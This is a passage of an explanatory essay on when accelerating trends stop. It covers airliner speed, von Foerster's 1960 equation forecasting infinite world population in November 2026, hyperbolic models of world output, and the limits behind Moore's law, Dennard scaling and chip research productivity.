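Passengers also save less time with each doubling of speed. A 5,800 km flight from Paris to New York takes 6.4 hours at 900 km/h, leaving aside take-off and landing. Doubling the speed saves 3.2 hours, and doubling it again saves 1.6, while the time spent getting to and through the airport stays the same. Noise reduced the market further. Supersonic aircraft produce a boom along their whole path, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which confined Concorde mainly to ocean routes.

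Today's airliners fly about 20 doublings below the speed of light. Orbital speed, a more relevant limit for travel between places on Earth, is about 30 times their speed. Governments and engineers can relax some of the constraints that did stop the trend. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the US aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and the American company Boom is developing an airliner to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, which would still be slower than Concorde.

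Kurzweil's best reply is to restrict the law to information technologies. Kelly likewise observed that most of the curves Kurzweil had popularised concerned information, and that energy technologies, in which he included transport, solar power and batteries, were generally not doubling in the same way. The restriction has some basis in Kurzweil's mechanism, because a faster computer helps engineers design the next one, while a faster aeroplane does little to help with its successor. But solar power, which Kelly had listed among the slower energy technologies, went on to grow exponentially, so the division between information and energy does not reliably predict which trends will last.

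Restricting the law also weakens the forecast that rapid progress in computing will speed up progress in other technologies. Today's aircraft designers have far more computing power than Concorde's designers had, but they have used it mainly to make airliners quieter and cheaper to run, rather than faster, because that is what airlines pay for.

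## World population and the forecast of infinity for November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published the paper *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to almost two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026. This forecast is unusually easy to check because it included both a date and a margin of error, which few forecasters have given for an accelerating trend.

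### The 1960 formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, so that the population follows something like a logistic curve, as fruit flies in milk bottles do. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that humans might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate compete for food and space, but people can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then control hazards and produce food more effectively, and so grow faster.

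They wrote N for the population and assumed that its percentage growth rate is a₀·N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are positive constants. This is the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p with p = 1 + 1/k, so growth is hyperbolic for any positive k. The solution is

N = C/(t₀ − t)^k

where C is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. To estimate the constants, the authors collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

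N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from this curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population.

The predicted date had a margin of error of ±5.5 years. The authors added that, with the same formula and the evidence available in their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure only how closely the data fix the date if the growth law holds until then. They leave out the chance that the law fails, which was a much larger source of uncertainty. Johansen and Sornette later found that, even among hyperbolic curves, dates decades apart fitted the data almost equally well.

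The formula also breaks down in the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper points this out and explains that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back. It therefore recognizes that its growth law applies only to a limited stretch of history.

The doubling time follows from the formula. Let T be the time left until t₀. The population has doubled when the time left has shrunk to a value T′ such that C/T′^k = 2C/T^k, which gives T′ = T·2^(−1/k). The doubling time is the difference between them:

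T − T′ = (1 − 2^(−1/k))·T

With k = 0.99 the bracket equals 0.503, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the following ones about 17, 8 and 4. Infinitely many doublings would fit before the end of 2026.

The first predicted doubling came nearly on time. World population grew from about three billion in 1960 to six billion in 1998. The next doubling, to twelve billion, was due about 17 years later, but United Nations demographers no longer expect it to happen.

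### The growth rate turned first

The table compares the formula's values with current estimates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The last two columns give the average yearly growth over the decade starting in that row's year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Formula's growth, next decade | Actual growth, next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
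| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. The mathematician James Serrin revisited the forecast in *Is Doomsday on Target?* (*Science*, 1975), and Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the equation as on track through 1973. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked the forecast again in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987), which is listed in his *Papers on World Population*.

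Umpleby was right that the population was ahead of the formula. Current estimates put it about 8% above in 1987, down from about 13% in 1973. The lead disappeared about halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. In his 2010 conference talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms noted that humanity was still slightly ahead in 1994, but that data up to 2010 no longer supported the model. The formula's figure was more than 50% too high by 2010 and more than three times the actual population by 2020.

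The change was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires this rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked in the 1960s, at 2.1% a year in 1968 in the series used by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. It fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve.

The delay arises because a population is the sum of all its past growth, so a few fast decades can hide a slowdown for a long time. If annual growth is one percentage point below the forecast, the population takes about ten years to fall 10% below it, and the 1960 data already scattered around the curve by 7%. Two reports that the population was on or ahead of schedule were therefore weak evidence that it was still accelerating, even though the whole forecast depended on that acceleration.

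Growth rates are also an imperfect guide because they fluctuate. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 lowered world population growth for a few years, just as the paper appeared, and growth then recovered. A forecaster in 1975 would have needed to know why growth was slowing to tell whether the falling rate was another temporary dip.

### What the authors meant by it

Von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth leads to, and did not expect infinitely many people, as TIME (1960) reported within weeks of publication. The date was partly a joke, since 2026.87 falls in the middle of November and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026.

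He meant the mathematics seriously. *Science* printed a batch of letters in March 1961, beginning with one from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961). According to SciTechDaily (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors vigorously defended both their equations and their conclusions. The demographer Ansley Coale joined the argument that June. In April 1962 the authors wrote again to distinguish a projection, which works out what follows from stated assumptions, from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen.

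By that distinction, the date was a projection. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two millennia. But the authors also forecast that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They based this on how little the population had strayed from the curve through several technological revolutions, and concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

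Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and the paper also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to control births, since nobody wanted shorter lives. The authors calculated that the birth rate had to fall by about half, which meant an average of a little over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method.

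Readers were never quite sure how seriously to take the forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) and found that von Foerster himself once mistook a parody for serious criticism. He sent *Science* a withering reply to the letter, then hurriedly rewrote it when he learned of his mistake just before publication. MacEachern also found a letter to von Foerster from a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, who wrote that women would soon solve overpopulation if the law let them choose how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she had said.

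Others treated the ironic forecast as serious. According to SciTechDaily, some textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation at face value, and a chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary.

Debate over how the forecast was intended resumed in autumn 2026 as the date approached. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an assessment that the economist Javier Birchenall wrote for *Science*. He credits the hyperbolic curve with beating conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks von Foerster mistakenly treated the demographic conditions of his own time as permanent. Birchenall points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the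 age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026), a complex-systems scientist who had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, replied that Birchenall had missed its irony. Rocha says the paper was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system able to regulate itself, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits curbed population growth. The paper's closing pages support the second claim, but the text is less clear on the first, because von Foerster and his coauthors stressed how well past data had fixed the date. Birchenall's criticism also holds whatever von Foerster privately believed, since many readers did take the curve as a forecast.

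### Why growth slowed

Demographers explain the slowdown with the demographic transition, a sequence that most countries have at least begun. At first, birth and death rates are both high, so the population grows slowly. Then better food, sanitation and medicine lower the death rate while the birth rate stays high, and growth speeds up. Later, couples have fewer children, and growth slows again.

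Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population growth accelerated because more children survived, not because people started having more of them. Falling death rates could not speed up growth forever, since a death rate cannot fall below zero. After that, only rising birth rates could have kept growth accelerating. Birth rates fell instead, as parents came to expect their children to survive, moved to cities and gained access to contraception.

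Neither food nor space ended the trend. The authors were right about food. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was wrong to predict in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions would starve in the following two decades whatever anyone did. Space is a hard limit, but it was almost useless for timing the end of the trend, because the formula reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the singular date.

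Forecasters would have learned much more from a limit on the growth rate. The Hutterites, a North American religious community whose women had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century, grew by about 4% a year, and hardly any population has grown faster through births alone. The formula's growth rate passes 4% in 2002 and 14% in 2020. A demographer in 1960 could have ruled out the last 25 years of the curve from what was known about human reproduction, without predicting anything about contraception or family size. This limit would still have placed the end of the trend about 25 years too late.

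Better evidence was available in 1960, though it was mixed. Birth rates had been falling in France since around 1800 and in most of western Europe since the late nineteenth century. The authors used world totals to avoid the effects of migration and local fluctuations, but totals also hid that population growth had already stopped accelerating in some countries. But the United States was in the middle of its baby boom, with well over three children per woman, so it was not clear that fertility would stay low in rich countries.

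Birth rates have fallen roughly as the paper recommended. The global rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and the UN puts fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD, a Canadian policy institute. Some governments did impose control, most harshly in China under the one-child policy. But fertility also fell in many countries that never limited family size, so the change was much closer to what the Nova Scotian woman had asked for than to a tax on large families. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too and past growth left the world with many young adults. It is now about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and it is rising by a little under 1% a year.

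In its 2024 projections, the latest full edition, the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, the 2019 edition projected a population of 10.9 billion and still growing in 2100, while the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086. Demographers underestimated growth in the 1960s but have overestimated it more recently.

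Forecasters could be tempted by those revisions to extend the decline in the same way. Birchenall ends his essay with a parody in which the world's population shrinks at Japan's current rate of 0.77% a year until nobody is left. The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko revisited the 1960 equation and used their model to produce a scenario in which the population crashes by 2064. According to Gizmodo, Zaccone told reporters that the scenario was an illustration and "not a forecast".

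### The same curve in world output

Population left the hyperbolic path, but some economists think that world output may still be on one. The idea grew out of a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who explained von Foerster's pattern by the spread of ideas. One person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else, so a discovery can benefit the whole world however many people there are. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, then technology A improves at a percentage rate proportional to population:

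(dA/dt)/A = g·N

Here g is a constant. Kremer combined this with the economist Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology raises incomes only briefly before extra children bring them back to subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, population is then proportional to a power of technology, A^m, so population's growth rate is m times that of technology, or m·g·N. A growth rate proportional to N means p = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster had found.

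Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years, and on a natural experiment that depends much less on those estimates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By about 1500, the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and the smallest had the least, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the idea that more people produce more inventions, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

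In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. He used a growth law that allows the percentage growth rate to rise with output, and added random shocks so that events such as the Black Death could alter the path of growth. He then fitted the model and simulated it thousands of times from 2019 onward. The median run reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

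Roodman also showed that this behaviour can arise from an economic model as well as from a curve fitted to one series. Standard growth models, such as Robert Solow's, assume that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman let the economy invest in technology as it invests in factories. In his example, an economy doubles its inputs and its technology over a generation, so output rises fourfold. The larger output pays for more investment, so in the next generation everything triples and output rises ninefold. Growth keeps accelerating for as long as technology responds to investment in this way.

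In Roodman's model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is 1 in 10^69, assuming the equations are right. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model stops working at some point and that the human economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, simulated output collapsed instead of exploding.

The check that exposed the population forecast also works here. Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047 has output rising about 60-fold as the time left shrinks from ten years to one, which implies an annual growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the years remaining. For 2019, with 28 years remaining, that is more than 6% a year. Actual output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of less than 4% a year. It had grown faster between 1950 and 1973, at almost 5% a year, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's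 figures. In 2019 output was close to the curve, but its growth rate was far below the rate the curve implied, much as with population in the 1980s.

Roodman found the same problem by testing the model against each date in turn, using only earlier data. The last four values, all since 1990, were lower than the model predicted. He leaves open whether this is a permanent slowdown or a pause of a century or so, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

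### Smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps

Much of the evidence for smooth acceleration comes from the distant past, where the data are poorest. For most of history, researchers calculate output by multiplying the estimated population by an assumed subsistence income ($400 a year in Roodman's first entry), so the output figures are population figures in another unit. The population figures are rough too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas is a standard source, wrote that they had "not often" simply pulled their numbers out of the sky.

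Errors of a few million people in such figures greatly change the estimated growth rate. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE, growth of 0.0045% a year. Growth was four times as fast if the earlier population was really 2 million, and the population shrank if it was 8 million. Published estimates for 10,000 BCE range from 1 to 10 million, so nobody knows whether the population grew over those five thousand years, let alone whether its growth sped up.

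No plausible error in the data could eliminate the overall acceleration in population growth. Growth of 1% a year would turn 4 million people into more than 80 billion in a thousand years, so growth must have been far slower than that for nearly all of human history. We can't tell from the ancient data how growth rose from near zero to modern rates.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that growth accelerated in a few jumps. In his account, the economy grew exponentially in each of three periods, doubling about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since industrialisation. A series of faster and faster exponentials looks like a hyperbola over a long enough span. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the evidence for a smooth hyperbola was weak, largely because the early data are unreliable, and that separate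 periods of growth explain the record at least as well.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be accelerating towards a date in this century. If it comes in separate periods, it should stay roughly steady until something as important as farming or industry comes along. With only three past cases, we have only a very rough idea of when that might be.

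Roodman's own test gives some support to dividing growth into separate periods. If his model were right, the actual values should be scattered evenly across the range of its predictions. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data. In a series of 14 values, three such surprises in a row would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like a break than part of one smooth curve. The steadier growth since 1990 is also what we would expect from Hanson's account.

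The demographic transition is another reason to doubt the date of 2047. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. But the model also includes a stage at which rising incomes reduce fertility, after which greater wealth no longer brings more potential inventors. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that this change ended the path to a singularity in about 1960. The number of researchers can still outgrow the population for decades, because rich societies can train a larger share of their people as researchers and poorer countries have many talented people they have never had the money to train. But it cannot do so forever, and Roodman thinks any new explosion would most plausibly come from artificial intelligence, which could produce more ideas without more people.

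## Computer chips: which limits stopped which trends

People use the name "Moore's law" for several trends in computer chips that improved together for decades and then diverged. The number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip kept doubling into the 2020s. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, almost stopped rising around 2005. Energy efficiency still improves, but at about half its earlier pace, and transistors no longer get cheaper as quickly as they did. A forecaster who predicted in 2000 that Moore's law would soon end was right about clock speed but badly wrong about the number of transistors.

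### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore was research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. On a simple chip, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But one defect can ruin a whole chip, so beyond a certain complexity too few chips work and the cost per component rises again.

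A simple model shows how this produces a trend. Suppose a chip costs F to make, however many components n it has, and a fraction e^(−n/m) of the chips work. The cost per working component is

F·e^(n/m)/n

which is lowest when n = m, at about 2.7·F/m. Cleaner manufacturing raises m, so the cheapest chip becomes more complex and each of its components costs less. Moore put the best number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason why it should not continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

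The most complex chips followed Moore's line closely. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, changed the doubling time to two years. He expected the slowdown to begin in about 1980, because a new type of memory chip seemed able to sustain the old pace. But the new memories suffered from random errors and never caught on, as Moore (2003) told a conference of chip engineers in *Keynote Transcript*. The slowdown began at once, about five years earlier than he had expected, and the new pace matched his prediction.

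That pace then lasted for decades. Thorstad cites 3,500 transistors on a leading chip in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold rise, or 25 doublings in 50 years. The 2022 figure is for Apple's M1 Ultra, which is two chips joined in one package. Using Nvidia's H100, a single chip from the same year with 80 billion transistors, still gives a doubling about every two years.

### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

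Smaller transistors used to be better in almost every way. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why with a rule that engineers call Dennard scaling. Under this rule, as summarised in Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the power used per unit of chip area stays constant as transistors shrink.

A transistor's gate, the part that turns it on and off, stores electric charge. The power needed to keep charging and discharging it is roughly

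P = C·V²·f

where C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Now divide every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, κ. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of its insulation, so it falls by a factor of κ. The charge on the gate, C·V, falls by κ². The current that moves this charge falls only by κ, so the transistor can switch κ times as fast. The new power is

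(C/κ)·(V/κ)²·(κ·f) = P/κ²

Each transistor also takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so the power per unit area does not change.

Chipmakers typically cut dimensions by 30% per generation, which makes κ about 1.4. Each generation therefore fit twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, into the same area with the same power. The energy per switch, C·V², fell by a factor of κ³, or nearly three.

All this required the voltage to keep falling, and for a long time it did, from 12 volts to 5 and then lower. The obstacle was the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on. Some current still flows below the threshold, shrinking exponentially as the voltage falls. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs a drop of about 60 millivolts for each tenfold reduction in current. That number is (kT/e)·ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and e the charge of an electron.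 It does not depend on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. If engineers lower the threshold by 0.1 volts, the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor rises about 46-fold.

Leakage became serious as threshold voltages fell. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that it rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips.) In 2003 Moore suspected the supply voltage would stop falling at around one volt, though he added that he had often been wrong about limits. Twenty years later it was about 0.7 volts.

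By the same formula, however, a fixed voltage means that power per unit area doubles with every generation if the clock keeps speeding up, and rises by 40% even if the clock speed stays the same. By the mid-2000s, leading processors already produced about as much heat as a fan could remove, so chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds.

Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz (3.8 gigahertz) in 2004, so clock speed doubled every 2.7 years on average. Another twenty years at that pace would have led to more than 600 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. In 1996, Intel forecast that its 2011 processors would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. They had about a billion transistors but ran at less than 4 gigahertz.

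The speed of light would have limited clock speeds later than heat did. At 600 gigahertz, light travels half a millimetre per clock cycle, and large processors are nearly 30 millimetres across. A forecaster who relied on this limit would have expected clock speeds to keep rising for many years after heat had stopped the increase.

Engineers later solved most of the leakage problem. In 2003 Moore showed a design with a gate that wraps around three sides of the transistor, and Intel began selling chips built this way in 2012. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older kind could leak about 520 watts, while the same number with wrap-around gates would leak about a hundredth of a watt. But the new transistors still need about 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, so they did not bring back Dennard scaling.

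### More processors instead of faster ones

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. A program benefits only if it can divide its work among them. If a share α of the work can run in parallel on k cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − α) + α/k)

Under Amdahl's law, a program that can split 95% of its work among cores can run at most 20 times faster than it would on one core, however many cores it has.

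*How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017) concluded that designers still needed serious improvements to reach an exaflop, or 10^18 calculations per second. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that mark in 2022. It had 8.7 million cores and ran the standard test at about 65% of its theoretical peak, which by Végh's version of Amdahl's formula means that less than a ten-millionth of the work was sequential. Végh had already found that this share had fallen roughly exponentially for 25 years. Amdahl's law is exact, but engineers can often reduce the sequential share. Their success on the standard test, solving a huge set of equations, does not help a program whose steps must follow one another.

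Specialised processors were the other way to work around the limit on clock speed. Graphics processors such as the H100 do the same operation on many numbers at once, so many arithmetic units can share the circuits that control them. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than a Pentium 4, but can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

Designers also saved energy by using numbers with fewer bits. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts it about 16-fold. That is four doublings of efficiency, but designers can't repeat it because there are hardly any bits left to cut. A trend that includes such one-off savings will make the underlying technology seem to improve faster than it does.

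Growth in energy efficiency slowed much less than growth in clock speed. Ho and colleagues cite measurements in which the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The improvement per decade fell from a hundredfold to 13-fold.

### Density, price and the cost of a factory

Transistor counts used to rise partly because chips got bigger. Ordinary processors can hardly get any bigger now, because the machines that print them can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's H100 already covers 814. More transistors now have to come from packing them more tightly or joining several chips together. Nvidia's Rubin processor, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, about four times as many as the H100 had nearly four years earlier. That matches Moore's pace of doubling every two years, but only because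 Rubin joins two main chips, each with at most about twice the H100's count.

Growth in transistor density has slowed too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, three years after its 3-nanometre one. By the company's figures, the new process fits at least 15% more transistors into the area of a typical chip. The old pace would have almost tripled the number in three years.

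The names of these processes are misleading, because the 2 or 3 nanometres doesn't refer to the size of any part of the transistor. Ho and colleagues give the distance from one gate to the next as 48 nanometres in a 3-nanometre process, and in its 2022 roadmap the industry expected this distance to shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. But Ho and colleagues estimate that the smallest feasible transistor is between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. The H100 has one transistor for every square of about 100 by 100 nanometres, so density could double roughly 5 to 11 more times before reaching the limit set by the size of atoms. Manufacturing difficulty and cost are slowing density growth well before that limit.

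The price of a transistor had fallen even faster than transistor counts had risen. By Moore's estimate, the average price dropped from about a dollar to a five-millionth of a dollar over some 35 years, halving roughly every 19 months. The industry's revenue still grew 80-fold, because it sold 300 million times as many transistors at the end of that period as at the start. If demand had grown only a millionfold, revenue would have fallen, and nobody would have paid for the next generation of factories.

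In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm found that price declines had slowed for memory chips, Intel's processors and chips made by contract manufacturers such as TSMC. TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade reports in 2025 put the price of a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, at about $20,000 for its 3-nanometre process and about $30,000 for its newer 2-nanometre process. If those reports are right, and density rises by only 15%, each transistor costs about 30% more in the newer process. Customers may still pay because the newer transistors use less energy, but Moore's original argument was that denser chips would make components cheaper.

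Chip factories have become far more expensive. A leading one cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, while TSMC's first three in Arizona account for $65 billion. TSMC expanded its Arizona plan in March 2025 to a total of $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do.

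### Eighteen times as many researchers

A trend can also stay steady while the research effort needed to sustain it grows. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measured chip research as an effective number of researchers, meaning how many college graduates the research money could have hired. They added up the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies and divided the total by the average earnings of college graduates. For companies that make much besides chips, such as IBM and Toshiba, they counted only part of the budget, based on the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

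Research productivity is the improvement obtained per unit of research effort, measured here as the yearly percentage growth in transistor density per effective researcher. Between 1971 and 2014, growth stayed at about 35% a year while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.7% a year.

The estimate depends on the wage used. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented. If so, the industry's budget could hire fewer researchers of constant quality than the calculation implies. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this in two different ways, productivity fell by 5.6% or 5.8% a year, which is still an 11- or 12-fold fall over the whole period.

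Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, questions its use of percentage growth to measure progress. After 25 doublings, one more doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, each researcher had become well over a million times more productive. Both descriptions are correct, but percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether exponential growth can last.

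The economists estimate that research productivity in chips falls by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in density, which makes p about 0.8 in the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p. As in the earlier calculation for computing power, density then grows exponentially if research effort does. Effort growing 6.7% a year gives density growth of about 34% a year, which is Moore's law. This agreement doesn't test the growth law, because the economists derived the 0.2 from the same two growth rates. On these numbers, the trend depended on extra researchers, and if research effort had stopped growing, the growth rate of density would have halved within about 15 years.

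This decline looks modest compared with those in other fields. For the US economy, research productivity falls by about 2.5% for every 1% of progress. Chips advanced so far because each gain made the next one only slightly harder to find, and because the industry kept increasing its research effort to compensate.

The chip industry could afford to do so while revenue grew quickly, but growth fell from about 14% a year over the 35 years that Moore described to less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2014. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines about falling research productivity, attributes a large part of the slowdown in computing to the unsustainable growth in research effort. This is plausible, but the voltage limit would have stopped Dennard scaling whatever the budget. Demand for AI chips has since raised revenue sharply.

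### Predictions of the end

In 2003, Gordon Moore told engineers, "No exponential is forever, but we can certainly delay 'forever'" (InternetNews, *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'*). He also called another ten years of Moore's Law "probably straightforward" (Kanellos 2003, *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*). Despite its title, the 2005 article *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* reported that he gave the trend another 10 to 20 years before transistors approached the size of atoms.

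| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1968 | Moore: insulating layers thinner than about 100 nanometres will be unreliable | Layers were about 2 nanometres thick by 2003 |
| 1975 | Moore: yearly doubling until about 1980, then every two years | The slowdown began at once, and the new pace lasted for decades |
| 2001 | Kurzweil: Moore's law will end by 2019 | Transistor counts kept rising at close to their old pace |
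| Early 2000s | Industry roadmap: leakage will use more power than switching by the late 2000s | Leakage was under 2% in a 2014 study |
| 2003 | Kanellos, quoting Moore: at least ten more years | Right for transistor counts, but clock speeds levelled off within two years |
| 2005 | Moore: another 10 to 20 years | Density slowed towards the end of that period, well short of atomic size |
| 2016 | Industry roadmap: transistors will stop shrinking after 2021 | They continued to shrink, but more slowly |

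Moore also recalled believing that features could never be much smaller than one micrometre, about two wavelengths of visible light. When chipmakers switched to ultraviolet light, he lowered his limit to a quarter of a micrometre, and they passed that too. By 2003 they were printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light they used.

His mistaken limits applied to particular methods and materials, such as visible light, which engineers could replace. His estimate of the minimum voltage held up much better because the difficulty came from heat, and changing a transistor's material does not remove the effects of heat. An analyst assessing a proposed limit can ask what would have to change for growth to get past it. If a different light source would be enough, the limit is weak evidence that the trend will end.

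### How far away the physical limits are

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. Resetting a bit to 0 destroys the record of whether it was 0 or 1. The basic laws of physics do not let that difference vanish, so it must survive somewhere else, in the random motion of molecules. The minimum heat is

kT·ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

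per erased bit at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

To compare this with a real chip, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least about 30 transistor switches. By their scaling rule, a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as many, or 480. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy is 1.4 × 10^−18 joules per operation. The H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 500,000 times the minimum, so its energy efficiency could double about 19 times before reaching this limit.

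Landauer's bound is a hard limit on erasing information, but not on computing. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that an operation such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information and need not produce heat. The physicist Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations alone. Such a computer would recover and reuse the energy of each step. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but these circuits usually have to run slowly to save energy, and any real machine must still erase its errors.

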